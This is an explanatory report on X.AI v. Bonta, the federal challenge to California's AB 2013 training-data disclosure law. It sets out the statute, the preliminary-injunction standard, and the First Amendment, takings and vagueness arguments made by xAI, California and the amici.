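# X.AI v. Bonta: the March 2026 ruling on California's AI training data transparency law (AB 2013)

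## The law, the lawsuit and what the court had to decide

*X.AI LLC v. Bonta* is a federal lawsuit over California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used to train their systems. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. xAI, the company Elon Musk launched in 2023 that makes the Grok models, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in his official capacity. It asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would have suspended enforcement of the law during the lawsuit. Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal court for the Central District of California denied the request on 4 March 2026, but xAI could still gather evidence and take its claims to trial.

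### Training data

A generative AI system produces new text, images, audio or video by imitating patterns in a very large set of examples, called its training data. Developers buy or license some datasets and assemble others from public and private sources. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes the training process. Engineers first clean the data by removing duplicates and incomplete entries, then convert it into tokens, which are numbers that stand for words, characters or phrases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token by processing an enormous number of them. This stage occupies thousands of graphics processors for weeks and costs millions of dollars. The result is a foundation model, whose raw answers can be chaotic. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model with a smaller, better dataset, much of it labelled or selected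 by hand, until it handles particular tasks reliably.

Both sides agree that training data matters. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), cites the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out", and xAI told the court that a model is only as good as its training and the training only as good as the data. California concludes that buyers should know something about the data, while xAI concludes that its rivals should not.

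### What AB 2013 requires

*California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) added two sections to the Civil Code. Section 3110 defines terms, and section 3111 sets out the duty to publish.

A "developer" is any person, partnership, corporation, or state or local government agency that designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies an AI system or service for members of the public. The developer's affiliates and a hospital's medical staff do not count as the public, so the law does not cover a tool that a company builds only for its own corporate group. A substantial modification is a new version, release or update that materially changes the system's functions or performance, expressly including changes made by retraining or fine-tuning. A retailer that fine-tunes another firm's model for its own customers can therefore become a developer. The law firm Alston & Bird, in *California passes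 generative AI training transparency bill*, listed shopping assistants, customer-support chatbots and virtual try-on features among the products the law could cover.

The duty applies to generative systems released on or after 1 January 2022 that Californians can use, whether free or paid. Developers had to post their first documentation by 1 January 2026, and since then must post it before each public release of a system or a substantial modification of one. They post it publicly on their own websites and file nothing with a state agency. "Training" includes testing, validation and fine-tuning, so the datasets used to check a finished model count along with those used for its initial training.

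At the centre of the documentation is a "high-level summary" of the datasets. It has to address twelve topics, which fall into five kinds:

| Kind of information | What the summary must address |
|---|---|
| Origin and rights | The sources or owners of the datasets; whether they contain material under copyright, trademark or patent, or lie wholly in the public domain; whether the developer bought or licensed them |
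| Size and content | The number of data points, for which general ranges will do, with estimates for datasets that keep changing; the types of data points, meaning the kinds of label in labelled data and the general characteristics of unlabelled data |
| People | Whether the datasets include personal information; whether they include aggregate consumer information, meaning data about groups of consumers without individual identities |
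| Purpose and handling | How the datasets serve the system's intended purpose; whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise changed them, and to what end; whether it used synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble real data |
| Dates | The period over which someone collected the data, with a notice if collection continues; when the developer first used the datasets |

Six of the twelve topics begin with "whether", and a yes or no might be enough for most of those, although xAI told the court that it could not be sure. The other six call for some description. xAI's objections apply most strongly to a few of these, because it claims trade secrets in the sources and sizes of its datasets and in its methods of cleaning them. The summary must include all twelve topics but is "not limited to" them.

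The law exempts three kinds of system. The first has the sole purpose of helping to ensure "security and integrity", a term from California's privacy law that includes detecting security breaches and resisting fraud. The second has the sole purpose of operating aircraft in the national airspace. The third is developed for national security, military or defence purposes and offered only to a federal entity. The sole-purpose requirement makes the first two exemptions narrow, so a general chatbot that also helps security teams does not qualify. The law does not exempt small developers or trade secrets. It also has no enforcement clause, so the Assembly committee expected it to be enforced through the state's general statute on unfair competition.

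### What the legislature was after

AB 2013 contains no statement of purpose, so lawyers on both sides have had to look for one in the analyses that committee staff wrote in 2024, while the legislature was considering the bill.

The bill's author was Jacqui Irwin, a Democratic member of the Assembly. Her statement, which appears in both committees' analyses, argued that consumers could use the documentation to decide whether to trust a system, to "compare competing systems and services", or to guard against a product's weaknesses. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made a similar argument. They wrote that Californians did not know which data went into which product, and so could not make informed choices when they bought AI tools for a business or gave sensitive personal information in exchange for a service.

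In *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that transparency about training data helps identify and mitigate biases, address hallucinations (false output that a model presents as fact), and reveal privacy and copyright problems. They also quoted a letter of support from the California Labor Federation, a union body, about training data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". That phrase, which came from a lobbying group and not a legislator, later took on some importance in court.

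The two purposes support different sides of the legal argument. If the summaries exist so that customers can compare products, they resemble the labelling that states require of many goods. xAI can more easily argue that the state has taken an interest in the model's opinions if the purpose is to let the public find bias in what a model has learned.

Both analyses describe earlier and broader drafts, so they are a poor guide to what developers must now publish. The draft of April 2024 covered all AI and called for a description of each dataset. The Assembly committee's staff warned that even if no single item was proprietary, a competitor could combine the items and infer precisely which data a company had used. The committee therefore proposed the words "high-level summary of the datasets". In June the bill still required developers to publish sample values from their data and the dates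 on which they last used each collection, but the final text contains neither requirement. On 20 August, as Bloomberg Law reported in *AI Training Data Transparency Bill Passed in California* (2024), legislators narrowed the bill to generative AI, and a week later they passed it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 28 September 2024.

These changes help California now because they show that legislators trimmed the bill with competitors in mind, but they did not satisfy the industry. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations about the April draft, complained that it did not protect trade secrets and left key terms unclear. It also doubted that people could learn how a model performs in a particular use by knowing its training data. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, objected to the open-ended phrase "but not be limited to". xAI later made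 all of these complaints in its lawsuit.

### The lawsuit up to the hearing

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The complaint ran to 55 pages, according to the marketing-industry news site PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, and asked the court to declare AB 2013 unconstitutional and to bar Bonta from enforcing it against the company, first provisionally and then for good. The next day xAI posted a brief disclosure of its own. It described this as a precaution that gave away no trade secrets, and said it feared that California would find the document inadequate. The dispute is thus about how much more xAI might have to say, since it has already published something.

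The motion for a preliminary injunction followed on 16 January 2026. It rests on three constitutional claims.

xAI bases its speech claim on the First Amendment, which protects the choice to stay silent as well as the choice to speak. It argues that AB 2013 compels speech by requiring it to make statements about its datasets that it would rather not make. It also argues that the law is content-based, because the duty depends on the subject of the speech, and viewpoint-based, because in its view the exemptions favour some ideas over others.

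xAI's second claim concerns property. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it, and the Supreme Court has held that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Publication destroys it. On xAI's account, then, a law that forces publication takes the property whole, and AB 2013 offers no compensation.

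A law violates the constitutional guarantee of due process if it is so vague that people cannot tell what it requires or officials can enforce it as they please. xAI points out that AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point" or specify how detailed a high-level summary has to be. The company wrote that it could not tell whether the state expected 100 words or 100 pages.

xAI brought the speech and property claims as applied, which means that it attacked the law only as it affects xAI. In its motion it pressed the vagueness claim both as applied and on the law's face, that is, as a defect for everyone whom the law covers. The difference matters in practice, because a company that sues as applied needs facts about its own datasets and its own predicament. Hypothetical difficulties for the industry at large will not do.

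California filed its opposition on 2 February. According to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026), the state answered each of xAI's claims, arguing that the law does not require companies to disclose trade secrets, calls only for "factual and commercial information", and gives developers enough guidance. xAI replied on 9 February. The calendar of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2026) listed the hearing for 23 February before Judge Bernal in Riverside.

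### What xAI had to show

The judge did not have to decide at that hearing whether AB 2013 is constitutional. He had to decide whether to suspend it in the meantime, and federal courts have a separate test for that. It comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008), a dispute over whether the Navy could go on using sonar in training exercises in waters where whales and dolphins live. Whoever asks for a preliminary injunction must show four things:

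1. It is likely to win the case in the end.
2. It is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, meaning harm that a later judgment could not put right.
3. The balance of hardships between the two sides tips in its favour.
4. An injunction is in the public interest.

The justices called the preliminary injunction an extraordinary remedy that nobody is automatically entitled to. They also overruled the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, on the second point. That court had required only a possibility of harm.

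In a constitutional case, the first requirement, likely success, matters most. xAI argued that the loss of a constitutional right is irreparable harm in itself, and that neither the state nor the public has any interest in enforcing an unconstitutional law. If that is right, a plaintiff who shows a likely violation has largely met the other three requirements too. xAI also claimed more concrete injuries, saying that competitors would learn where its data comes from and that it would spend money on compliance that it could never recover from the state. But Judge Bernal treated likely success as a threshold, so the outcome of the hearing depended on whether xAI could show it.

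A plaintiff with a good case can still fall short of that threshold. Because the plaintiff bears the burden, the judge will deny the request whether he thinks the case will probably lose or cannot tell yet. On the speech claim, Judge Bernal was closer to the second position. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing" but not a likelihood of it, and that the information before him was insufficient for more, in a passage reproduced by the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy in *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*. The law firm Jones Walker therefore cautioned in *When Courts Become the Regulator* that he "was not blessing the law's constitutionality".

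The U.S. Supreme Court made the same distinction in *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981), where the plaintiff had won his injunction. A deaf graduate student had persuaded two courts that he would probably succeed in making his university pay for a sign-language interpreter. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the university had paid for the interpreter and he had graduated. The justices still sent the case back for trial on who should bear the cost. They wrote that treating the earlier rulings as a decision of the case "improperly equates 'likelihood of success' with 'success'". Judges rule on preliminary injunctions quickly and on incomplete evidence, so their findings do not bind anyone at trial. The same applies when an injunction is denied, so xAI can still try to prove later what it could not show in February.

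People still read such orders as forecasts, with some reason. In *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, the legal scholar Samuel Bray writes that a preliminary injunction can protect the court's options for a final remedy, preview the final decision, or speed that decision up. He notes that a wrong prediction about the merits harms some of these functions more than others. xAI had a respectable argument that it needed an injunction to protect the court's options, since no later judgment could restore the secrecy of published information. Under the *Winter* test, however, that argument counted for little unless xAI could also show that it would probably win.

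### Three levels of scrutiny

xAI's chance of winning its free speech claim depended largely on how closely a court would examine the law. A court could apply one of three tests, two of them named after Supreme Court decisions from the 1980s. The tests are listed here from hardest to easiest for the state to meet.

**Strict scrutiny** requires the state to prove that a law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling government interest. Courts generally apply it to content-based laws, and few laws survive it.

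**The Central Hudson test**, a form of intermediate scrutiny, applies to commercial speech, meaning speech tied to a commercial transaction. The state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary.

**The Zauderer test** applies to laws that require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell. Courts uphold such a requirement if it is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome.

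xAI asked for strict scrutiny and maintained that AB 2013 would fail the intermediate test too. California, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), replied that the law regulates commercial speech and that Central Hudson sets the standard.

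## xAI's view: California is compelling protected speech

xAI denies that the summaries are commercial speech at all. On its account, a company that prefers to say nothing about its training data has a First Amendment right to say nothing, and California can override that right only by passing strict scrutiny. xAI set out this argument in four pages of its January motion. It has added a good deal since, because the ruling of 4 March depended on the question of commercial speech, which those pages had left alone.

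### The right to stay silent

The best-known cases on compelled speech concern belief. In 1943, for example, the Supreme Court held that public schools could not make children salute the flag. AB 2013 does not require xAI to profess a belief, so the company needs a rule that also protects a refusal to disclose facts. It relies on two later decisions for this.

The closer precedent is *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988). North Carolina required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of the money they collected went to charity. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement even though the figure was true, described the fundraiser's own business, and was something a donor might well have wanted to know. It reasoned that making people say something they would have left out "necessarily alters the content of the speech", that freedom of speech includes the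 choice of what not to say, and that fundraisers don't lose that freedom by being paid.

In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), the US Supreme Court allowed the organisers of Boston's St Patrick's Day parade to exclude a group that wanted to march under its own banner. A parade is very different from a web page about datasets, but the Court gave a broad description of a speaker's right to choose what to say. The right covers "statements of fact the speaker would rather avoid", and business corporations have it as well as ordinary people.

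Three weeks after losing in the district court, xAI filed *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which backed drug companies that had asked the Supreme Court to review an Oregon law requiring them to justify their prices to the state. In it, xAI's lawyers called the training process the "secret sauce" behind its models and argued that forcing the company to talk about it would help rivals and leave little reason for anyone to invent new training methods. They also quoted *Hurley* for the view that a speaker's reason for staying silent does not matter. That helps xAI because it can invoke the right to silence simply by being unwilling to speak, without proving that the summaries would reveal trade secrets, as it must to show a taking.

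However, the justices in *Riley* treated compelled speech and compelled silence as equivalent only "in the context of fully protected expression", and in *Hurley* they acknowledged that a state may require factual disclosures in commercial advertising. These precedents therefore support strict scrutiny of AB 2013 only if xAI's summaries are not commercial speech.

### A duty to speak on twelve topics

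xAI next argues that AB 2013 is content-based, since an official could not tell whether xAI had complied without reading what it wrote. Besides *Riley*, xAI cited *NIFLA v. Becerra*, on notices in pregnancy centres, and *X Corp. v. Bonta*, on social-media companies' reports about content moderation, as cases in which such a duty triggered strict scrutiny.

California's law sets the topics but leaves the wording to the developer, which is less intrusive than dictating a script. xAI, again citing *Riley*, responds that strict scrutiny can apply even when the government does not dictate a particular message. In its Supreme Court brief, xAI also argued that courts would surely have applied strict scrutiny if Oregon had forbidden drug companies to explain their prices to the public, so they should do the same when Oregon orders the companies to explain them. The same comparison could be made between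 AB 2013 and a law that forbade AI developers to discuss their training data.

This part of the case needs no evidence about what legislators wanted, because the twelve topics are in the statute.

### The claim that California is targeting a viewpoint

Courts are even more suspicious of a law that favours one opinion over another, and xAI argues that AB 2013 does this in two ways.

xAI first points to the exemptions for security, aviation and defence systems. According to xAI, California has decided that the training data behind those systems is important enough to stay secret, while the data behind a creative-writing model is not. The company calls the exempted purposes "proxies for viewpoint discrimination". This is hard to accept, because a program that detects network intrusions and a program that writes poems do different jobs but don't take opposite sides on anything. Elsewhere in the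 same motion, when defending its trade secrets, xAI instead took the exemptions as a sign that California knows the information is valuable and confidential, a reason unrelated to viewpoint.

The second argument concerns bias, and xAI has made it since the start of the lawsuit. In the complaint of December 2025, according to National Law Review's *The Unmaking of Grok* (2026), the company based its call for strict scrutiny on the legislative history, in which the bill's supporters expected the summaries to help "identify and mitigate biases". The reasoning has several steps:

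1. A model draws its conclusions from its training data, so a developer that chooses the data also influences what the model will say.
2. To call a dataset biased, an official needs some idea of what a balanced one would contain.
3. A developer that must publish its sources, and knows that the state is looking for bias, may drop sources that officials would dislike.
4. The state would then have changed the model's answers without ever ordering a change.

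xAI supports this with two Supreme Court decisions. *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) concerned a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using pharmacy records of doctors' prescriptions in their marketing. The justices looked at the legislature's stated purpose and concluded that the law burdened speech because of its content and was aimed at a particular viewpoint. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), on Texas and Florida laws about how social-media platforms moderate posts, they wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". xAI treats the choice of training data much as the justices treated a platform's choice of posts. Both shape what the public ends up reading, and in both cases, it argues, the state wants a different balance.

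This argument depends more on inference about the legislature's motive than xAI's other First Amendment arguments do. In *Sorrell*, the justices could quote findings that Vermont's legislators had enacted with the law. xAI applied the justices' sentence about the legislature's "expressed statement of purpose" to AB 2013, although it had conceded twelve pages earlier that AB 2013 has no such statement. It relied instead on a committee analysis, and the harshest phrase it quoted from that analysis was the California Labor Federation's remark about biased data. None of the law's twelve topics mentions bias, and the law attaches no consequence to data that someone finds biased. *Moody* also differs from this case, because Texas and Florida wanted to change what platforms displayed, whereas xAI can comply with AB 2013 and keep every dataset it has.

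The viewpoint discrimination theory has some basis, since the legislative staff who hoped for less bias presumably expected somebody to act on what the summaries revealed. xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, has not dropped it. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, published in July 2026, described viewpoint discrimination as part of the company's appeal.

### The fallback: a poor fit with the state's own goal

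xAI gave little space to whether AB 2013 would survive strict scrutiny. It argued instead that the law fails even intermediate scrutiny, and so the harder test as well, because it does little to help consumers make informed choices about AI.

AB 2013 concerns what goes into a model, while buyers care about how well it works. Test results, such as those in the model cards xAI publishes, are more direct evidence of that. xAI thinks a list of datasets is useless to the average consumer but could be exploited by competitors. However, its argument describes "an exhaustive list of the raw datasets", which overstates the law's requirement of a high-level summary. Correcting this does not simply favour California, because a vaguer summary burdens xAI less but also gives customers less information.

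xAI's other complaint is about old models. Because the duty reaches back to 2022, it covers some that hardly anyone still uses, and a summary of a forgotten model cannot help a customer choose between current ones. xAI added that the cost of finding and cataloguing the information rises with the age of the model. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it does not go very far for this particular plaintiff. xAI began building models in 2023 and first released Grok-1 that November, so the 2022 date catches nothing of its own. Since it is suing as applied, it can complain only of having to describe its early Grok models. A judge who agreed could excuse it from doing that and still require a summary for the current ones.

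### What changed on appeal

In its opening brief to the Ninth Circuit in May 2026, xAI called Judge Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno reported in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). xAI now had to address his classification of the summaries as commercial speech. He had reached it by drawing on *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit rejected the drug companies' challenge to the Oregon law.

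xAI's answer is a narrow definition: commercial speech is speech that "does no more than propose a commercial transaction". An advertisement does that, but a web page about datasets offers nothing for sale. The words come from a Supreme Court decision of 2001, *United States v. United Foods*. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief on California's side, pointed out that the justices had written "usually defined", and that xAI had left out the "usually".

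xAI uses this definition to argue that the relaxed tests do not apply. It told the Supreme Court that when a company advertises, the state may make it add facts so that customers are not misled. But if the company is saying nothing, xAI argues, there is no advertisement to correct and no commercial speech to regulate, so the state is simply compelling speech.

xAI also attacked the wider definition for having no limit. Under *Stolfi*, as it reads the decision, any information about a product counts as commercial if a customer might take it into account. Customers might like to know why Rolex prices its watches as it does, how many hours junior bankers work at Goldman Sachs, or whether a carmaker privately thinks that a competitor's SUV is better than its own. On xAI's reading a state could demand all of it. The usefulness of the information to consumers would put it in the category with weaker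 protection, and the same usefulness would then serve as the substantial interest that justifies the demand. A test of that kind, xAI argued, is circular and would hardly ever stop a state.

This is xAI's strongest argument. It doesn't depend on guessing motives or proving what xAI's datasets contain, and California can answer it only by saying where its power stops. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where that limit was at the hearing in November, as Popular AI reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). Even if xAI is right that the Ninth Circuit's definition is too broad, it could still lose. A narrower definition might well include what went into a product, which is much more closely related to the sale than bankers' working hours are.

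xAI's argument about economic motive is weaker. When it is unclear whether speech is commercial, courts ask, among other things, whether the speaker had a financial reason to speak. xAI says it has none, since it would gain nothing from these disclosures and would prefer not to make them. But as Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology replied, a food producer has no financial reason to print saturated fat content on its packaging either. If a speaker's reluctance were enough to make speech noncommercial, few compulsory labels would count as commercial speech.

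xAI also singled out two of the twelve topics: how the datasets serve the system's purpose, and why the developer cleaned them. Here xAI sees a resemblance to *X Corp.*, where the Ninth Circuit objected to making companies reveal their opinions on contested matters. These topics are a better target than the number of data points, because a developer has to give reasons as well as facts. The reasons are likely to be dull, though. A developer that removes duplicate records to improve its model takes no side in a public controversy by saying so.

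In its fallback argument, xAI said California had failed to justify the law because it had offered only "consumer curiosity" as its interest, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). xAI said Judge Bernal recognised that this was insufficient but denied the injunction by speculating that California might find a better justification later in the case. *Riley* also helps xAI here, because the justices thought North Carolina's interest in telling donors how fundraisers spend their money was less weighty than the state claimed. California disputes that curiosity is its only interest, so xAI's argument depends on how the appeal judges describe the state's interest. Popular AI reported that xAI added in its 4 September reply that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect.

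*Stolfi* remains the main obstacle, because a Ninth Circuit panel ordinarily has to follow the court's earlier published decisions. xAI therefore argued to the panel that its case was different, since Oregon's drug companies report to a state agency, whereas AI developers must address the public. That argument is in tension with its Supreme Court brief, where xAI had complained that *Stolfi* treats speaking to the public and speaking to the government alike. Only the Supreme Court or a larger Ninth Circuit panel could overturn *Stolfi*. According to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day*, the drug companies first ask in their petition whether a reporting requirement is subject to intermediate scrutiny, and survives it, whenever it aims to correct "information asymmetries" about a product. Moreno's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* (2026) reports that the justices asked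 the federal government on 22 June 2026 whether they should hear the case.

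## The view of California and its supporters: the summaries are product information

California argues that the summaries are ordinary product information. In February it called them factual and commercial. On appeal, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), the state argued in its 15 July brief that the summaries help consumers decide whether to use a model "relative to other options on the market", and added, "That is classic commercial speech." The first quotation comes almost word for word from Judge Bernal's order.

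### The state's argument

Most of the twelve topics call for plain facts, such as how many data points a dataset contains, when collection began and whether the developer bought a licence. The developer knows these facts, but its customers don't and can't find them out by using the product. Someone who tries a chatbot for a week learns how well it writes, but not whether its training data included personal information. The law also does not require developers to disclose their model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) or the architecture of their systems, as Jones Walker noted.

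AB 2013 lets developers choose their own wording, which also distinguishes it from the social-media law in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. In a passage that The Volokh Conspiracy reproduced, the Ninth Circuit objected that that law made a company restate its content-moderation practices "in language prescribed by the State". Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST) pointed out that xAI can also print an explanation beside any figure in its summary that it thinks will mislead readers.

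The state's reason for wanting the summaries is less settled. Transformer reported that the state wants to give consumers accurate information for their purchases, while Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* described "an important governmental interest" in transparency to the public. The consumer rationale makes the summaries look more like commercial speech, but California would then have to show that buyers would use them. The public rationale is easier to satisfy because the public includes journalists and researchers, but it is less closely tied to the sale of a product.

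California has also moved away from the Central Hudson standard. Transformer reported that by July both the state and LASST wanted "rational basis" review, the most lenient kind, which in this field means the Zauderer test.

### LASST's argument for the Zauderer test

LASST filed its brief on 22 July with eighteen groups and ten scholars. The groups include child-safety and privacy organisations and the National Association of Voice Actors. The scholars include the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Zephyr Teachout and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

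According to LASST, courts apply Central Hudson to laws that restrict commercial speech and Zauderer to laws that require it, unless the required disclosure fails Zauderer's conditions. xAI says the Supreme Court has applied Zauderer only to misleading advertising. LASST replies that the Ninth Circuit extended the test to other purposes in *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), and argues that AB 2013 meets each of the test's conditions.

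The required information must be factual, which the Ninth Circuit takes to mean literally true and not misleading. LASST thinks xAI cannot object that the summary would be misleading, because xAI writes it and can correct any false impression.

The disclosure must also be uncontroversial, which is harder to define. The Institute for Law & AI traces this condition's present importance to *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), where the Supreme Court refused to apply Zauderer to notices in pregnancy centres because they concerned abortion. Companies can now argue that even a factual disclosure loses the lenient test if its subject is controversial. Training data has attracted controversy, including lawsuits against developers by newspapers and others. LASST answers that a disclosure becomes controversial when it makes a company take sides or convey a message at odds with its mission, and that a connection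 with some public debate is not enough. That seems right for most of the twelve topics. For example, a developer that reports copyrighted works in its data has not taken a position on whether it was entitled to use them. LASST also says that xAI has dropped its argument that the summaries are controversial or go beyond facts.

Finally, the requirement must not be unjustified or so burdensome that it discourages protected speech. In its complaint, xAI called the burden "onerous and economically devastating". LASST replies that xAI never explained what the burden was, that AI developers already publish model cards, and that xAI, recently valued at $250 billion, has posted a summary and is still in business. This is a fair answer on the cost of compliance but a weaker one on secrecy. xAI says the document it posted revealed nothing secret, so its survival so far doesn't show what a fuller summary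 would do.

### Who would use the summaries

LASST responds to xAI's claim that the law serves only "consumer curiosity" with a long list of interests. The table compares the main ones with what the law requires developers to publish.

| Interest | Example from LASST's brief | Closest topics in AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Models sometimes reproduce email addresses, phone numbers or confidential text from their training data | Personal information; aggregate consumer information; cleaning |
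| Copyright exposure | A business that uses an AI product may face liability for infringement | Protected material; purchase or licence |
| Professional duties | An investment adviser needs to know whether a tool has absorbed inside information | Sources or owners; purchase or licence |
| Bias | A diagnostic model trained only on patients over a certain age may miss symptoms in younger ones | Types of data points; cleaning |
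| Child safety | Researchers have found child sexual abuse material in several prominent training datasets | Sources or owners |

AB 2013 explicitly requires disclosures about privacy and copyright, so those interests are the easiest to defend. On copyright, LASST can also cite offers by Microsoft, OpenAI and Google to protect some customers against intellectual property claims, which suggest that customers worry about such claims. But a customer with that protection also has less need to read a summary.

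The link with child safety is weaker. In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, two of LASST's lawyers, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), note that people know about the abuse images in one widely used dataset only because outside researchers could inspect it. A developer's summary would alert anyone who followed the research if it named this dataset, but not if it said only "publicly available images". None of the twelve topics concerns illegal material. LASST relies here on the Assembly committee's analysis, which discussed the broader draft of April 2024.

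LASST's public health argument has the same difficulty. LASST wants people to know whether developers trained their models on data associated with suicidal thoughts or "AI psychosis", or selected data to prevent such harm. A developer might mention this when it explains why it cleaned its datasets, or it might say only that it removed duplicates and low-quality text.

LASST disputes xAI's claim that California is interested in the opinions of xAI's models. It argues that bias in this field often means that data does not represent the conditions in which a system will be used. A traffic model trained only on weekday commutes, for example, will predict weekend traffic badly. This is a good reply to the suggestion that officials can't identify bias without some ideological idea of balance, because recognizing this kind of error takes no political theory. But LASST's examples fit AB 2013 poorly,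 because traffic forecasts and medical diagnosis are typically jobs for predictive systems, and the final law covers only generative AI. The hiring software that Whitmer and Rashkovich mention may fall outside the law for the same reason. Moreover, some people who look for bias in a general chatbot will look for political slant, and xAI objects to exactly that use of the summaries.

### The listener's side of the First Amendment

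xAI treats an order to speak and an order to be silent as equivalent. LASST rejects this with the help of the constitutional scholar Robert Post, whose article *The Constitutional Status of Commercial Speech* (2000) it quotes.

In Post's theory, when people argue about politics or religion, the Constitution protects them as speakers, because they are taking part in public life and the state should not tell them what to say. It protects commercial speech for the sake of the audience, who need information to make decisions. In 1976, for instance, the Supreme Court struck down Virginia's ban on advertising prescription drug prices in a case brought by consumers who wanted to know those prices.

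If the audience's interest is the one that counts, a disclosure requirement differs from a ban because it gives buyers more information rather than less. Post therefore wrote that in commercial speech "the autonomy of speakers is not at stake, only the conveyance of information", and that a state advances constitutional values when it requires fuller information. On this view, xAI's reluctance to speak matters little.

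Post's theory helps California only if a court first decides that the speech is commercial, which xAI disputes. Post also wrote of "accurate and useful information", so a summary with no useful information for buyers would not serve the value he had in mind. The Supreme Court has not adopted the theory in full, either. Alongside Post, LASST cites Justice Stephen Breyer's opinion in *United States v. United Foods*, but that was a dissent. The majority held that mushroom producers did not have to pay for advertising they disagreed with, and so gave some weight to the wishes of businesses even where the speech only promoted a product.

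The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University makes a similar argument in its brief. According to the institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that promote the free flow of accurate information about commercial products. The institute thinks AB 2013 meets that standard because it informs users and does not appear to burden xAI's speech unduly. Stephany Kim, a legal fellow at the institute, said in its statement that AI companies "shouldn't also be the ones deciding what the public gets to know" about their systems.

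An organisation devoted to free speech sees the law as compatible with the First Amendment, which helps California. But the institute hopes that transparency will help people decide "as both consumers and citizens", and including citizens complicates the state's case. A citizen may want to know about training data in order to vote or campaign for regulation, without buying anything. To the extent that the summaries serve that purpose, they are less like product labels.

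### Accountability and competition

Other supporters focus more on oversight than on purchases. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, joined the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and researchers in filing a brief. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), they argued that undisclosed training data can hide personal information, illegal material and several technical faults, and that "these problems cannot be reliably assessed from model outputs alone."

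One fault on their list, benchmark contamination, bears on xAI's claim that test results are more informative to buyers than a list of datasets. A benchmark is a standard set of questions for comparing models. If the questions were in the training data, a model can score well by repeating answers it has seen, so buyers who rely on test results have some reason to care about training data too. But a high-level summary will rarely show whether this happened, because developers need not disclose whether they checked for benchmark questions and removed them. The dates of collection may at least show that the data is newer than the test.

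While preparing the brief, CAIDP also made a safety argument in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). It suggests that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against the use of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that outsiders cannot tell whether developers have done it. AB 2013 requires developers to say whether they cleaned their data and for what purpose, but it gives nobody the means to check. CAIDP says that accountability also needs independent evaluation and rules to prevent harm, and AB 2013 provides neither.

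The Open Markets Institute (2026), which campaigns against monopolies, joined a brief by the AI Coalition of Data Integrity. The institute's spokesperson Karina Montoya said that a handful of companies were becoming gatekeepers of AI, and called transparency a prerequisite for "accountability, competition, and democratic oversight". The reference to competition supports California if it means that the summaries would show regulators who controls valuable data. But if it means that smaller developers could learn from the summaries how to build better models, it is close to xAI's complaint and hard to reconcile with California's position that the law reveals no trade secrets.

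### How far the comparison with an ingredient list goes

LASST calls a summary "the functional equivalent of an ingredient label". The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group that signed the brief, made the same comparison in a press release (S.T.O.P., 2026). Its legal director said xAI wanted AI to be the one product exempt from the rule for cereal boxes. Whitmer and Rashkovich add that food manufacturers resisted nutrition labels for decades, and that drug companies fought the disclosures Congress required after thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects. These examples are a reason to be sceptical when an industry predicts ruin, but they don't show that a particular disclosure is useful.

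The comparison works well on the points that matter most for commercial speech. In both cases the seller states what went into a product, which the buyer can't easily find out otherwise. The comparison also suggests the limit that xAI says California's argument lacks, which is that a state could ask only about a product's contents.

xAI's own lawyers have used the comparison. According to LASST, which cites the transcript of the hearing on 23 February, they likened training data to ingredients when they argued that the datasets were trade secrets. "xAI cannot have it both ways", LASST wrote. The company can to some extent, because a manufacturer may describe its product as a mixture of ingredients and still object to publishing the recipe. But the comparison makes it harder for xAI to argue that a statement about its data has nothing to do with the product it sells.

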